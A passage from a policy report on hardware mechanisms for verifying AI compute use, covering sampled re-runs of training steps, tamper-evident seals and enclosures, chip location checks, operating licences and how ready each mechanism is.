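5. The developer and inspectors securely re-run parts of the training, to confirm that the transcript leads to the logged weights.

A snapshot without a matching transcript would suggest an undeclared run. Inspectors could also use the transcript to check rules that can't be checked by measuring power use, such as a ban on training with examples of computer attacks.

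Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so inspectors would repeat a random sample of its steps. If a fraction p of the logged steps is false and inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false step is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the steps are false, inspectors who check 100 steps have a 63% chance of finding at least one false step. The table shows how many checks they need for greater confidence.

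| Share of steps that are false | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of steps inspectors need to check hardly depends on the length of the run, so sampling takes little compute relative to a large run. A training step for Llama 3.1 405B took about 6.2 seconds on 16,384 H100s, so inspectors with 128 H100s would need about 13 minutes to repeat one step and less than three days to repeat 299. But if a developer falsified only one step in 10,000, checking enough steps to be likely to catch it would take the same cluster about nine months.

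The formula assumes that the developer must submit hashes of every step before learning which ones the inspectors will check, and that repeating a false step always exposes it. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors have to accept small differences, which a cheating developer might exploit. If a check caught only half of the false steps, 299 checks would detect fraud in 1% of steps 78% of the time instead of 95%.

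Baker and colleagues later extended Shavit's checks from training to inference. They listed detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-running as an open problem. They also described devices outside the chip, because many chips already in use aren't secure enough to keep a trustworthy log. Shavit had acknowledged that some older chips might never be suitable.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets someone prove a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Shavit considered such methods too slow for large training runs. The technique also has a loophole for inference. Kimpson and colleagues cite 2026 research in which a "hollow" model could pass the proofs using little computation.

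### Certificates, taps and guarantee processors

Attestation shows which firmware a chip is running. A signed workload certificate would also identify the program, the model and the data, probably as hashes, so that inspectors could compare them with the company's declaration. But a hash shows only that a program matches a known copy. Someone still has to work out what the program does, and an owner could deliberately make it hard to understand. Baker and colleagues count this among the main unsolved problems.

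Network taps could check the declaration without relying on the chip's own security if they recorded the data itself, not just its volume and destination. A trusted cluster, which is a small group of chips that both sides have examined and can guard, would then repeat parts of the declared work to check whether the resulting data matches what the taps recorded. The cluster would handle the developer's most valuable secrets, so the developer needs to be sure that only the verdict leaves it. A tap also can't record work that stays inside a single chip.

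FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, places a "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip inside a secure enclosure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this processor would monitor every instruction and all data going into or out of the chip. It could count operations without double-counting them, and check them against agreed rules. An attacker who defeated this one processor would defeat the whole system. FlexHEG's effect on the AI chip's speed is unknown.

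The table compares these devices with the current sensor that Gargiulo and Kulp tested.

| Mechanism | What it observes | How it protects secrets | What existed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed workload certificate | Program, model and data on the chip | Inspectors receive hashes and test results | Secure startup and confidential computing, but no proven way to recognise disguised programs |
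| Network tap with trusted cluster | Data passing between chips | Analysis stays inside a jointly guarded cluster | Proposals and possibly suitable parts, but no known test of a complete system |
| FlexHEG guarantee processor | Instructions and data entering or leaving the chip | Only the result of an agreed check needs to leave the enclosure | Designs and open-source security processors, but no known working prototype |
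| External current sensor | Electric current in the power cable | It doesn't read the data directly, but fast recordings may leak information | Tests on single H200s |

The first complete test could be small. One team could run a declared training job on a few dozen chips while a second team tries to hide another job on those chips. A third team, without access to the declared model, could use a tap and a trusted cluster to look for the hidden job. Unlike separate tests of each part, this would show how often the third team misses the hidden job, how much the equipment slows honest work, and whether any secrets leak.

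### Why a complete account is harder to prove

Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared uses from ruling out undeclared ones. Inspectors can check a declared use by asking the operator for evidence and looking for false steps in it. An operator provides no evidence of a hidden run, so inspectors need compute accounting to establish how every chip's time was used.

Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 H100s spent thirty days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, on a training run at 30% of their peak speed. If the chips really achieved 40%, the run took only three-quarters of that time. That left 1.8 million chip-hours for a hidden run of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. Every declared step is genuine, so p is zero and the sampling formula gives a zero chance of detection, however many steps the inspectors check.

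To prevent this, inspectors need to know how fast the declared work could have run. Baker and colleagues treat estimating that speed as another research problem. Inspectors could run a sample of the work on a trusted cluster, but a small cluster may not behave like a large one, where chips spend more time waiting for one another.

The inspectors' task gets harder over longer periods. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 H100-hours. This is nearly 10% of what 10,000 chips can provide in a month, but only 0.8% of what they can provide in a year. To rule out a slow hidden run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of a year's chip-hours. Honest operators lose time to faults, repairs and abandoned experiments, and may not have records that complete.

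An operator could also use one genuine run to account for the time of two groups of chips, so each chip has to sign the logs it produces. Kimpson's monitor would help close the remaining gaps because it flags any work that doesn't match the declaration.

### Rented chips

When a company rents chips, a registry and location checks show nothing unusual, so the evidence has to come from who the customer is and what it runs. But renting makes some technical checks easier. A customer controls the programs it runs but not the server's operating system or hardware, so an honest cloud company can trust its own readings without any new security features. Rahman and Tajdari's program could use such readings today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal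 threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

A customer can get around a single cloud company's records by renting from several. In the earlier example of ten companies secretly working for one buyer, each cloud company could recognise that its own customer was training a model, but not that all ten were training the same one. Signed workload certificates might reveal the connection. Sites that train a model together regularly synchronise their weights, so cloud companies could look for matching hashes. But changing a single weight at each site would give every copy a different hash while barely affecting the model. Researchers would need to develop a comparison that tolerates small changes without revealing the models of honest customers.

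The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which are also AI models. A program that only distinguishes training from inference therefore can't determine whether the exemption applies. An inspector would need to see the code or a certificate for a known program.

All of these checks depend on the cloud company's honesty. A company that wants to keep a profitable customer can alter its records, just as any other owner can. Regulators would then need evidence outside the company's control, such as signed counts from the chips or readings from a current sensor on their power cables.

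## Protecting the mechanisms against tampering and abuse

A chip that reports on its owner needs protection from that owner, who keeps it in a private building and has plenty of time to try to tamper with it. Computer security normally protects a machine's owner from outsiders. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that earlier work on chip security aimed largely to keep users' data private, whereas here the users may be the attackers. Honest owners worry that someone will use the mechanism to spy on them or shut down their machines.

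### From a reseller to a state laboratory

Owners differ in how much they would spend on cheating and how much they fear getting caught. O'Gara and colleagues use three levels, which fit the cases in earlier sections roughly as follows:

- **Minimally adversarial:** A reseller with a few hundred chips would spend little and badly wants to avoid discovery. Signed firmware, device keys and ordinary seals would probably be enough.
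- **Covertly adversarial:** A front company or secret AI project would spend heavily but has to stay hidden. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) designs mainly for this level and gives the example of a clandestine project with $1 billion. A state laboratory that is secretly breaking a treaty also belongs here, with better equipment.
- **Openly adversarial:** A government that has left the treaty or seized the chips doesn't care who notices.

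At the middle level, security depends largely on whether the attacker has to break each chip separately. If the $1 billion project bought 30,000 chips at $30,000 each, it would have $100 million left to defeat them, or about $3,300 per chip. That wouldn't pay for weeks of a specialist's time on every chip, but the $100 million would be plenty if one firmware flaw worked on all of them.

Designers should therefore worry most about attacks that, once developed for one chip, work on many others. Device keys already differ from chip to chip. Where a chip only has to check someone else's signature, *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends storing just a public key, which a thief can't use to forge signatures. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs, so that defeating one would compromise only a fraction of the world's chips.

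### When a broken seal is enough

Tamper evidence lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, but doesn't prevent it. Tamper resistance makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, but not all. A device can also respond to tampering, for instance by erasing its keys.

Making tampering detectable is enough if cheating requires altering many chips and inspectors come often. Suppose an owner has altered 500 of 10,000 sealed chips. Inspectors who examine 59 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If they recognise only half of the broken seals, they need to examine about 120 for the same chance of detecting the tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for making tampering detectable, an approach modelled on nuclear inspections, over trying to make chips that nobody can open.

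A tamper-evident seal only helps if someone inspects it. If a smuggler copies a chip's key and ships the chip to Shanghai, the broken seal goes with it, and a computer left behind can use the copied key to answer the location checks. Remote checks therefore need keys that are hard to extract, unless inspectors also visit and count the chips.

Inspectors may also check the seal too late. A large cluster can finish a forbidden run in a month, so an annual inspection might not expose it until eleven months after it ended.

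| Use | Protection needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at an inspected site | Tamper evidence | Inspectors can see both the chips and the seals |
| Keeping a log of past work | Tamper evidence with frequent visits | A broken seal shows that the log may be false |
| Checking location remotely | Tamper resistance for the device key | The seal leaves with the chip |
| Guaranteeing what a chip will do in future | Tamper resistance and a response that disables the chip | The forbidden work could be over before anyone visits |

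*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) makes a similar distinction for FlexHEG, the design that puts a second processor beside the AI chip to check its work. It treats tamper evidence as sufficient for verification, but for promises about future use it calls for an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get past the checks.

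### Protections from phones, banks and arms control

With secure boot, a chip checks the maker's signature on its firmware before running it. Rollback protection makes the chip reject older firmware versions, which may have known flaws. Phones, personal computers and game consoles use secure boot, though hobbyists have bypassed it on several popular consoles. Secure boot detects altered firmware but not altered circuits, and Petrie and Aarne warn that it doesn't fully withstand physical attacks.

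Sensors inside a chip can detect abnormal voltage, temperature or light, which may mean that someone is trying to make the chip malfunction. Bank cards have had such sensors for decades. They are harder to use in AI chips, because an AI chip's power draw can jump by hundreds of watts in normal use and the sensors have to distinguish those jumps from an attack. They also won't detect tampering elsewhere on the circuit board.

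A sensor mesh is a layer of fine wires around the whole device. Cutting or moving a wire changes the mesh's electrical properties, and a controller then erases the keys inside. Banks protect payment keys with security modules that work this way, including IBM's. The highest level of FIPS 140, an American government standard for cryptographic hardware, requires a device to detect intrusion and erase its secrets. But *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the current version wasn't written with hostile states explicitly in mind, so the banks' experience is better evidence of how these modules hold up against criminals than against state laboratories.

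A mesh also needs power. If its battery runs out while the chip is in a warehouse, an attacker can open the enclosure without setting off the alarm. O'Gara and colleagues suggest powering chips throughout shipment, much as shippers power refrigeration for frozen food.

An enclosure can avoid the battery problem by using its own irregularities as a physical unclonable function, or PUF. No two enclosures have exactly the same electrical properties, so a circuit can measure them at startup and calculate a key from the result. Drilling through the wall changes the measurement, so the chip can't recover the key or decrypt its secrets. Once running, the same circuit can monitor for intrusion. This kind of PUF protects the space inside the enclosure, unlike one that measures only the chip's memory cells.

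Inspectors can also use random patterns that need no electronics. American weapons laboratories developed an arms control tag made of reflective particles in clear resin. An inspector photographs the tag under light from several angles and compares the pictures with earlier ones. Such a tag could serve as the seal between a chip and its board. The International Atomic Energy Agency has long used random marks inside its metal seals in a similar way.

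Simpler seals have a poor record. In the 1990s, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that it had used cheap, simple methods to defeat all 94 types it tested. A government should have an independent team attack any seal before relying on it to protect a treaty.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a radio system that protects a whole server. It fills the enclosure with weak signals and measures the echoes, which change if someone opens the case or inserts a tool. They also recommend making the parts of a machine check one another's identities, so that nobody can move a genuine chip to a different board. This concern is realistic, because there were reports in 2023 of assembly lines where workers rebuilt consumer graphics cards for data centres.

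### Why AI servers are hard to seal

Most of these protections come from devices that produce little heat. An enclosure adds thermal resistance, meaning that the chip inside gets hotter for every watt it uses:

temperature rise = power × added thermal resistance

A layer that adds 0.02°C per watt would warm a 25-watt security card by half a degree but a 700-watt H100 by 14°C, and newer chips use more power. The designer could leave the cooling surface outside the enclosure, but would then have to stop an attacker from getting in through it.

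Liquid cooling removes more heat but needs pipes that pass through the enclosure wall. The mesh has to surround every pipe without blocking it, and technicians need to be able to reach leaking joints. Changes in coolant temperature or pressure could also trigger false tamper alarms.

Repairs also complicate sealing. If each chip has a 5% chance per year of a fault that a technician has to fix by hand, a sealed rack of 72 chips would need opening 3.6 times a year on average. Each repair would expose the other 71 chips. Sealing each chip separately would avoid this but require 72 enclosures. The owner could instead leave failed chips in place, but after four years about 19% of the rack's chips would be out of service.

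False alarms are tolerable with a seal that an inspector checks, because the inspector only has to look more closely. They are much worse with an enclosure that destroys the chip. If each enclosure triggered by mistake once in 100 years, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year, worth $30 million. Erasing only the device key would save the chip, but a trusted person would have to come and register it again.

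O'Gara and colleagues say that researchers have not yet tested existing protections extensively on high-performance AI chips. They suggest starting with reprogrammable chips if chipmakers won't cooperate. A useful test would be to run a sealed server at full load for months, measuring false alarms and chip temperatures while a second team tries to break in.

### The case against backdoors and kill switches

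Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post in August 2025 that Nvidia's chips have no backdoors or kill switches and shouldn't have any. He argued that hackers and hostile states can also exploit secret access built for one government, and that building it would destroy trust in American technology. He distinguished backdoors and kill switches from a phone's remote-wipe feature, which is optional and controlled by the user.

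His concern has a precedent. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which gave American agencies a built-in way to listen to encrypted calls. O'Gara and colleagues say privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use.

The Chinese government has raised the same fear from the buyer's side. According to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025), Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives the week before Reber's post to discuss American location-tracking plans and alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that China's cybersecurity regulator had asked whether location features could act as backdoors into secure systems. Nvidia firmly denies this, and the security specialists TRT World cites say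 location checks need not weaken a chip's security or expose customers' data.

In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman asks whether the rest of the world can accept chips that the United States could track and shut down. Buyers who can't accept this may turn to Huawei, whose chips an American registry would not cover.

One way to ease fears of remote shutdown is to build checks that cannot disable a chip. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence only reads data, and Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. This is more reassuring about current tools than future ones, because firmware can change after sale. A maker that can install a location check could later install a lock in the same way. The Act would also have the Commerce Department consider stronger mechanisms within two years.

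*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes open firmware and shared control to guard against abuse. Owners could compile each update from published code and review any information before it leaves the machine. The chip would accept an update only if several agreed parties had signed it, so no single government or company could add a lock.

Publishing code is a good way to address suspicion about software, but it doesn't show what is in the circuits. Nvidia publishes the code of its Fleet Intelligence agent, while chip designs are generally proprietary. Foreign inspectors could cut open a random sample of chips and compare them with a published design, but hidden circuits get harder to find as chips grow more complex. Chipmakers also worry that publishing too much would help competitors copy their designs.

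### Who sees the data

Owners who trust the chip may still not trust the people who receive its reports. O'Gara and colleagues list several concerns. Companies fear losing trade secrets, and armed forces don't want anyone to learn how much computing power they have. A government could use the reports to extend its surveillance, and hackers would have a new target. Even the fear of leaks could make AI developers race harder, because they would expect rivals to catch up sooner.

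Limiting the checks to data-centre AI chips would exempt nearly everyone. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. The limit would do little to protect the companies and armies that own such chips from abuse of the checks.

Coarse location would protect those owners better. An export official only needs to know that a chip is outside a restricted country, and timed replies can't reveal much more. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That distance adds about a third of a millisecond to the round-trip time.

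A 32 km circle reveals little in Singapore, but in a rural area it may contain only one data centre. Fleet Intelligence also collects much more than a coarse location, and owners who agreed to a location check might reasonably object to sharing the other data.

Another reply is to let the company hold its own data and hand it over only during an audit. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch's statement that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia". But TecnoAndroid describes a program that sends its readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Both accounts could be right if Nvidia stores the data and lets each customer control access to it. The customer would then depend on Nvidia to keep its word and resist government demands. Encrypting the data with a key that only the customer holds would be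 safer.

Data becomes less useful for catching a chip owner as that owner gains more control over it. According to TechCrunch, the tool also can't identify smuggled stock by itself. As a compromise, each chip could produce a short signed message containing only its identity, its region and the time. The owner could read the message before sending it but couldn't alter it, and a missing message would lead to a visit.

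### Operating licences

A location check helps officials detect a diverted chip, whereas an operating licence would stop the chip from working. In 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips, was planning a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, includes only the tracking requirement.

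Foster now plans to introduce the other half, a licensing bill, in 2027. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that the bill would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, and that each chip's licence would have to pass a check before the chip could connect. Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives were talking about the tracking rules in the current Act, so this is no evidence that licences are feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

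O'Gara and colleagues describe how a licence could work without an internet connection:

1. The licence provider, for example a government agency, writes a small file that states how much work one chip may do, and signs it.
2. The chip checks the signature against the provider's public key, which the maker has stored in memory that nobody can rewrite.
3. The chip confirms that the file names its own identity and has a higher number than the last licence it used. This stops the owner from sharing a licence between chips or using it twice.
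4. A meter on the chip counts the work, perhaps in clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a thirty-day allowance is about 4.4 × 10^15 cycles.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions in some of its processors, so the basic idea has a commercial precedent. Licences would also disable chips that had been hidden from detection, but only once the allowance ran out. A thirty-day allowance would be enough for 10,000 stolen H100s to finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

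### Why licences need stronger hardware

An owner who wants to defeat a detection system has to alter the chips and hide the alteration, whereas defeating a licence only requires keeping the chips running. A government that has seized a data centre has no reason to hide what it has done, so inspections and tamper-evident seals don't deter it. *Embedded Off-Switches* treats this case as its most ambitious threat model.

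Detection and licensing also require the hardware to protect different things. Detection mainly requires protecting information, such as a key. If an enclosure erases the key when someone opens it, the chip can no longer respond, which alerts the inspectors. Licensing requires protecting the chip's ability to compute, because an attacker who separates the arithmetic circuits from the licence check can use the chip without a licence. O'Gara and colleagues note that deleting information is generally easier than destroying a function. A secure licence therefore needs either checks built deep into the chip or an enclosure that ruins the chip before the attacker finishes.

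Mistakes also do more damage when chips need a licence to run. If ten million chips had thirty-day licences with evenly spread renewal dates, about 333,000 would need renewing every day. Without a grace period, a one-day failure at the provider would stop that many chips. Anyone who stole the provider's signing key could license every smuggled chip, and a government that controlled the provider could refuse to renew another country's licences. Reber's objection to kill switches applies much more strongly to licensing than to a location check.

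Petrie and colleagues would divide this power. In their design, a chip stops working unless it regularly installs an approved update, perhaps every three months. If three of five governments had to sign each update, no single government could change the rules, although any three could block an update by refusing to sign. The chip could always return to a permanently approved set of minimum rules, such as a limit on cluster size, to stop the signatories from imposing ever harsher ones. But owners who disliked a new rule could also return to the minimum rules, so these would have to be strict enough to prevent the worst uses on their own and still be acceptable to foreign buyers.

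## How ready each component is and how long the rest would take

The mechanisms range from operating licences, which exist only as designs, to attestation, which any owner of a recent Nvidia server can run today. Most others fall between the two. In the table, "deployed" means that customers or inspectors already use a mechanism, "prototype" means that someone has tested it on real hardware, and "on paper" means that only a design exists. A fourth stage, "piloted", would mean a trial with real operators and outside scrutiny, but none of these mechanisms is known to have had one.

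| Mechanism | What it shows | State in late 2026 | Missing research | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device key and attestation | Which chip replied and its firmware | Deployed on recent Nvidia chips | Cost of extracting a key, a common standard | Software on recent chips, new silicon for others |
| Physical fingerprint | Whether a chip matches an earlier measurement | Prototype on 24 H200s | Thousands of chips over several years | Software |
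| Chip registry | Who should hold each chip | On paper | Tags for unpowered chips, proof of destruction | Law and software, new packaging for tags |
| Timed location check | That a chip is outside a restricted country | Prototype on H100s | Failure rates near borders, attacks on a whole system | Software or firmware |
| Fleet Intelligence | A customer's inventory and reported locations | Deployed on over 100,000 chips | Independent attacks | Software |
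| On-site inspection | Which chips are there that day | Deployed | Portable equipment for offline clusters | Staff |
| Signed list of neighbours | Which chips share fast links | On paper | Protected counts and logs | Firmware, perhaps new silicon |
| Fixed sets | Which chips can work together | On paper | Secure approval of repairs | New silicon, or firmware on suitable chips |
| Bandwidth cap | That a group can't join a large training run | On paper | Hidden links, burden on honest users | Retrofit |
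| Satellite and power search | Large undeclared sites | Deployed for sites above about 10 megawatts | Blind tests on small sites | Nothing on the chip |
| Chip traces in published models | Type of chip that set the starting values | Prototype on six models | Full outside replication | Nothing on the chip |
| Protected operation counter | How much computation a chip did | On paper | Trusted readout and memory | Firmware or new silicon |
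| Classifier using chip readings | Training or other work | Prototype on up to eight chips | Disguises on large clusters | Software |
| External power sensor | The same, without the owner's software | Prototype on single chips | Tests in a whole data centre | Retrofit |
| Workload certificate and training transcript | Whether a declared run is genuine | On paper | Disguised programs, complete accounts | Firmware |
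| Network tap with trusted cluster | Whether data between chips fits the declaration | On paper | A complete test | Retrofit |
| FlexHEG guarantee processor | Whether work follows agreed rules | On paper | A prototype, its effect on speed | Retrofit or new silicon |
| Seals and enclosures | Whether someone opened a device | Deployed elsewhere, on paper for AI servers | Heat, repairs, false alarms | Retrofit |
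| Operating licence | That a chip has permission to run | On paper | A licence check that survives physical attack | New silicon for strong versions |

Many of the components already deployed serve another purpose, such as protecting cloud customers' data, so their years of commercial use are weak evidence that they would withstand attacks by a dishonest owner.

### Twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale

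*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the taxonomy from April 2026 that supplied many of the ratings in earlier sections, covers 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. The scale adapts technology readiness levels, which engineers use to rate an invention from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system in normal use):

- **Currently deployable (levels 7 to 9):** a functional prototype or a production system exists.
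- **Near-term (4 to 6):** the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D (2 to 3):** it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
- **Speculative (1):** nobody has a clear route from concept to device.

One author rated the mechanisms after reading policy and engineering papers published since 2022, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. No panel of engineers scored the mechanisms independently, and the paper acknowledges that secret work at chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. Some mechanisms get two ratings. For example, location checks are near-term if they use only software, but require R&D if they need new tamper-resistant hardware.

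The main finding is that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are the least mature. This is more accurate for a treaty that relies on remote checks than for one that allows on-site inspection. The paper builds its treaty system around six mechanisms. Four of them (operation counters, proof of training, FlexHEG and hardware off-switches) require R&D. The other two are physical inspection, which the paper rates as deployable, and controls on chipmaking equipment, which are partly in force. The paper also gives chip registries and power monitoring a strong role in a treaty, and both could start early.

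The count of 20 also overstates how ready the hardware is, because it includes customer identity checks, export controls and cloud billing records, which require little or no new hardware. Administrative measures like these make up most of the top tier.

A few ratings are already out of date. The taxonomy describes classifiers as untested against deliberate evasion, but Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, have now run such tests. It also repeats a 2024 statement that Nvidia's confidential computing couldn't cover work spread over several chips, whereas Nvidia now publishes attestation examples for groups of Hopper and Blackwell chips. Neither change moves a mechanism from the bottom of the scale to the top, but they suggest that a government basing decisions on such a table should update it at least once a year.

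### Six months or eight years

Published estimates of the remaining work range from months to most of a decade, largely because they time different things.

| Work | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Location check on chips that already hold keys | As little as 6 months | IAPS, cited by Transformer |
| One version of FlexHEG | Under 2 years to design and test, then installation on existing chips | Scher and Thiergart |
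| Major change to a chip's architecture | 2 to 3 years | Transformer |
| Mechanism built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread | Aarne and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |

The six-month estimate is for enabling a capability the chip already has. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors. Aarne and colleagues estimate five and a half to eight years, which includes developing mechanisms that chip companies have yet to develop and waiting until enough of the world's chips have them.

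Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimate a shorter time for FlexHEG because a guarantee processor could sit beside an existing chip, without waiting for a new chip design. A bandwidth cap wouldn't have to wait for one either, and they think it would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. They also argue that inspectors who can enter a data centre can often do without advanced technology. But they think the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed still need years of R&D, and they assume that governments strongly want an agreement to work.

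RAND's researchers are more cautious about chips that remain in an opponent's hands. They found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the H100's existing security features do not protect the chip's own operation from physical attack, and that making such mechanisms secure in an adversary's possession needs more research. This is consistent with Scher and Thiergart, because a device that is safe enough under cameras in an inspected building may be useless in a private one. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their FlexHEG proposal is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and say a high level of physical protection could take several years.

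All of these estimates assume that someone starts the work. Scher and Thiergart gave their two-year estimate in November 2024, so a team that had begun at once should have a tested FlexHEG device by now. No working prototype is known, but the estimate may still be right, because the two years would begin only once someone had fully staffed the project.

The work may also have a deadline. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so a handful of governments can impose a requirement on them, but this will get harder as China and others build their own factories. The taxonomy describes two scenarios, and this leverage fades by about 2032 in one and about 2036 in the other. If work on built-in mechanisms began in January 2027, the estimate by Aarne and colleagues would put widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, too late for the first scenario but in time for the second. Because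 these are scenarios rather than forecasts, they are better evidence that delay lowers the chance of success than that any particular year is too late.

### Why new silicon is slow

A new security block has to be in a chip's plan near the start of development, or it usually has to wait for the next generation. Engineers first settle the chip's main functions, then design and simulate the circuits and send the finished layout to a factory. They then test the first samples, correct faults and prepare for mass production, while server makers design boards and cooling for the chip. If testers find a flaw in the first samples, the factory may have to make new ones.

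A firmware update avoids this cycle, but it can only use hardware already on the chip. An update can make a chip sign a timed reply if the chip has a protected key, but it can't add memory that the owner can't reset. The table therefore distinguishes between software, a retrofit and new silicon. For the same reason, a chipmaker's cheapest option now may be to include spare protected memory and a secure processor before anyone has agreed how to use them.

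### How long the old chips remain

After the first chip with a new mechanism ships, the older stock still has to shrink in importance. Suppose the world's total AI computing power grows by a factor g each year, every new chip carries the mechanism, and nobody retires an old one. After t years:

uncovered share = 1 / g^t

The formula measures computing power, not the number of chips, so faster new chips help to bring the share down.

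Epoch AI projects that Google's data centre in Omaha will grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents by late 2028, a factor of 2.1 a year over about two years. This is one current guide to g, but one site can't represent the whole world, so the table also shows slower and faster growth.

| Years after the first covered chips | Growth of 1.3 a year | Growth of 2 a year | Growth of 3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
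| 1 | 77% uncovered | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 59% | 25% | 11% |
| 4 | 35% | 6% | 1% |

If the world's stock of computing power doubles every year, the four-year rollout that Aarne and colleagues assume would cover 94% of it. If growth slowed to 30% a year, more than a third would still be uncovered after four years, and reaching 90% coverage would take almost nine. An investment slump would therefore slow the spread of a new mechanism, even though fewer dangerous clusters might appear.

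The share also gives a misleading sense of safety, because uncovered chips remain even as it falls. Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's computing power implies a stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025. Doubling once would bring it to 44 million at the end of 2026. If all new chips carried a mechanism from then on, the uncovered share would fall to 6% in four years. But even if owners scrapped 5% of the remaining old stock each year, about 36 million H100-equivalents would still be uncovered, enough for 360 clusters of 100,000.

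Delay makes this permanent stock larger. With yearly doubling, about 62 million H100-equivalents would lack the mechanism if it started shipping in six months, and about 250 million if it started in two and a half years. A rough mechanism that ships early could therefore cover far more chips than a better one that ships later. The rough version would be the worse choice only if attackers could defeat it cheaply on every chip.

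Not every new chip would carry the mechanism, either. If makers outside the agreement, such as Huawei, supplied 10% of new computing power, the uncovered share after four years of doubling would be:

6.25% + 10% × 93.75% = 15.6%

It would never fall below 10%, however long the agreement lasted. The Chip Security Act would leave a similar gap, since its requirements apply only to exported chips. Chipmakers might put the same firmware in every chip to simplify production, but the Act wouldn't require owners in the United States to use it.

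This is a strong reason for anyone worried about diversion in the next few years to start with checks that work on existing chips. But even software checks work on only some of them. Fleet Intelligence's signed checks, for example, don't cover any H100s or H200s.

### Who does the research

Non-profit institutes and think tanks have produced most of the public designs. IAPS worked out delay-based location checks, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute analysed treaties, bandwidth caps and distributed training, and RAND proposed fixed sets. They publish their reasoning, so others can easily criticise it, but they can't change Nvidia's firmware or open its design files.

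Chipmakers and cloud companies can do both, but they keep most of what they learn private. In 2025, Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips and others across its data centres for security. Google probably has the longest practical experience with the problem. But it checks machines in buildings it controls, so its success wouldn't show how well the method works against a dishonest owner.

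Nvidia has made the most visible recent effort. Its chief executive said in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, that the company had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling. He also listed a new chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that a new team will test the national-security risks of Nvidia's products, services and customers. The team could run many of the missing attack tests, but outsiders would learn little unless Nvidia published the results, including the failures.

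Governments have funded relevant parts more than whole systems. DARPA's programme for tiny identity tags was meant for electronic components in general, and weapons laboratories developed reflective seals for arms control. In July 2025, the White House told the government in its AI Action Plan to explore location features on advanced chips, which gave the idea political support. Smaller companies have contributed mainly by finding leaks, as Lava did when it scanned the internet for exposed monitoring software. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing FlexHEG on two existing open-source security processors, OpenTitan and Caliptra.

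Budgets are published much less often than designs. The taxonomy recommends that governments fund R&D but doesn't estimate how much chip area or electricity the mechanisms would use, or how much they would cost to manufacture.

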